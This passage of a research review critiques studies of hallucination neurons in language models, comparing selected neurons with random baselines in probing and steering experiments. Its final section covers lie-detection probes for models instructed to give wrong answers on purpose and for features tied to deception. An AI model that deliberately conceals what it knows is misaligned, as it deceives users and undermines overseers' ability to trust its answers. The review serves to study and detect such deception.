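The definition of hallucination may explain some of the failures. In several of these domains, the model classifies inputs, such as code with or without a security flaw, and any wrong label counts as a hallucination. A model that labelled almost all code as safe would be wrong almost exactly when the code had a flaw. A "hallucination" probe could then succeed by detecting flawed code, which wouldn't help with legal questions. If the model had the opposite bias in another domain, the transferred probe might well score below chance. Small test sets, some with as few as 26 examples, probably also exaggerate the extremes.

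Transfer between more similar tasks is better but uneven. In Cavus and colleagues' study, the six transfers between TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open had AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868, all above the chance level of 0.5. The BioASQ and NQ-Open probes share no neurons, yet the NQ-Open probe has an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Its balanced accuracy there is only 54%, which shows that a poorly placed threshold can hide a useful signal.

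Vankadaru and colleagues trained detectors on one of two sets of medical exam questions and tested them on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transferred detectors scored 0.762 and 0.821, close to the scores within each dataset. In Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, they scored between 0.466 and 0.530. This fits the earlier finding that the detectors' pooled scores for those two models come mostly from telling the datasets apart.

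A similar problem affects detectors that are not sparse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that leading hallucination detectors owed much of their performance on one benchmark to a spurious correlation in the data. All the methods analysed scored close to chance on new kinds of data.

### Is the random-unit baseline too strong?

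One could object that random neurons from a trained network are not a proper null. A null baseline should show how a probe performs when there is nothing to find, but these neurons carry real information about the label. In a highly redundant network, random neurons could predict the label as well as the selected ones, so the lift could be zero even for a probe that detects hallucination very well.

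The objection is right that a small lift over the baseline is no evidence that the information is missing. A researcher who only wants a working detector also has little reason to care about the lift, and Gao and colleagues recommend a dense probe for that purpose.

Papers about hallucination neurons usually also claim that the signal is located in a particular small set of neurons. That claim should be tested against other neurons, because they are the alternative locations. Shuffled labels would be far too easy a test, since almost any neurons that carry the signal would pass it. Cavus and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should evaluate detection and localisation separately.

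Probe scores can't show whether neurons cause hallucination. Neurons that predict it only slightly better than random ones could still be its source. Suppose ten neurons produce a signal that makes the model guess, and hundreds of neurons in later layers respond to that signal. Random neurons would then predict hallucination well, even though the ten cause it. Conversely, a few neurons could predict hallucination far better than any others without affecting the answer.

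### Does the model use the selected neurons?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the models use the selected neurons by multiplying those neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, meaning they more often accepted false premises, followed misleading context, abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and gave harmful answers. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, tripling the activations instead of switching them off raises compliance by about seven to nine points.

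The paper reports no random-neuron control for this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the change is specific to the selected neurons. Tripling the activations of other neurons might also make a model less careful. The experiment also measures compliance rather than factual accuracy. The researchers chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly so that the model would still do well on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed, which favours sets of neurons whose removal does little harm to factual answers.

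Three later studies measured factual errors and included random neurons as a control.

| Study | Outcome | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vankadaru and colleagues, four models | change in the model's output | 0.012 | 0.008 | +0.0042 |
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma on TriviaQA | change in accuracy | −2.4 points | −1.4 points | −1.0 point |
| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma on BioASQ | change in accuracy | −0.9 points | +1.8 points | −2.7 points |
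| Vaddi and Vaddi, three models | change in hallucination rate | +0.19 points | about 0 | about +0.2 points |

Vankadaru and colleagues steered the activations of one layer on held-out questions. The 95% interval for the difference between selected and random neurons runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which just includes zero. None of their 16 comparisons between targeted steering and controls was significant after correction for multiple tests, and stronger steering did not reliably change the share of correct answers.

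This is good evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. The selected neurons had 1.5 times the effect of the random ones, and the interval includes larger ratios. Some comparisons also had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect much. Steering several layers together might work better.

The TriviaQA results of Cavus and colleagues do not support their claim that random neurons from the same layers failed to reproduce the effect of the selected ones. Accuracy was 49.6% in the unmodified model, 47.2% with the selected neurons suppressed and 48.2% in the random-neuron condition, so random neurons reproduced more than half of the drop. The remaining one-point difference is five answers in 500, and the paper's significance test compares the selected neurons only with the unmodified model.

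In MedGemma, the random-neuron condition raised accuracy by 1.8 points, from 48.6% to 50.4%, while suppressing the selected neurons lowered it by 0.9 points, a difference of 2.7 points between the two conditions. Because an arbitrary set of seven neurons changed accuracy more than the selected set did, the 0.9-point drop is hard to attribute to anything special about the selected neurons. Many random sets would be needed to show how unusual that drop is.

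If these neurons caused hallucination, suppressing them should make the model more accurate, but it became slightly less accurate. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% in Gemma and 46.7% in MedGemma. Small losses from both interventions look more like general damage than control over hallucination. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model kept its other abilities.

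Vaddi and Vaddi found that switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 points, or about seven answers across 3,600 questions, and that tripling their activations changed it by even less. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but not sufficient to control it.

Choosing neurons by their influence on the output might produce larger effects than choosing them by how well they predict the label. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly this approach, using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to truthful answers. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered performance on TruthfulQA and other benchmarks. General damage to the model could also cause these drops, so they need to be compared with the drops from suppressing the same number of random neurons.

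### Deception and concealed knowledge

The same four claims arise when researchers look for signs that a model is hiding something. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tested whether the right answer can still be read from a model's activations when it gives wrong answers on purpose. To get a direction, he averaged the difference between the activations at the correct option of a multiple-choice question and those at the incorrect options. For a new question, his method picks the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction.

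In eight models instructed to deceive, the method found the correct answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25. Dingeto also measured its accuracy on questions that the models could not answer even when they tried, and got 0.28 to 0.40. This is a better baseline for concealed knowledge than shuffled labels, because it includes any accuracy gained from clues in the wording of the options. It may still be slightly too low, because if the models rely on such clues, the questions they get wrong will tend to be those where the clues are misleading.

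A high headline accuracy can be misleading. Another of Dingeto's probes scored 0.985 but fell to chance in a test that separated the model's knowledge from its output. The probe had detected the output, which anyone could have read without looking inside the model. Shuffled labels would not have revealed this, because the information the probe detected was really there.

The main method reads a dense direction, so it does not test whether a few neurons carry the information. That would require comparing a probe on the k most informative neurons with one on k random neurons. The evidence that the model uses the direction is stronger. Adding it to the activations at a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for 150 random directions. Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat because most of them may hardly affect the answer. Dingeto therefore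 also tried the direction that corresponds to the option's letter in the output, which had no effect.

Work on deception with sparse autoencoders often compares probes on autoencoder features with probes on the model's hidden activations, rather than with random baselines. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) made this comparison on Gemma-2-27B and found that the features did about equally well or slightly worse on most datasets. This shows that the autoencoder preserved most of the relevant information, but it doesn't show whether a few selected features would beat a few random ones.

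*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) calls a few features "deception-associated" because their response reverses when the model is told to lie. With thousands of features to search, some may reverse for reasons unrelated to deception, such as the different wording of the instruction. Counting how many reverse between two honest instructions with different wording would give a baseline. The study did not change the features' activations, so it is also unknown whether the model uses them to lie.
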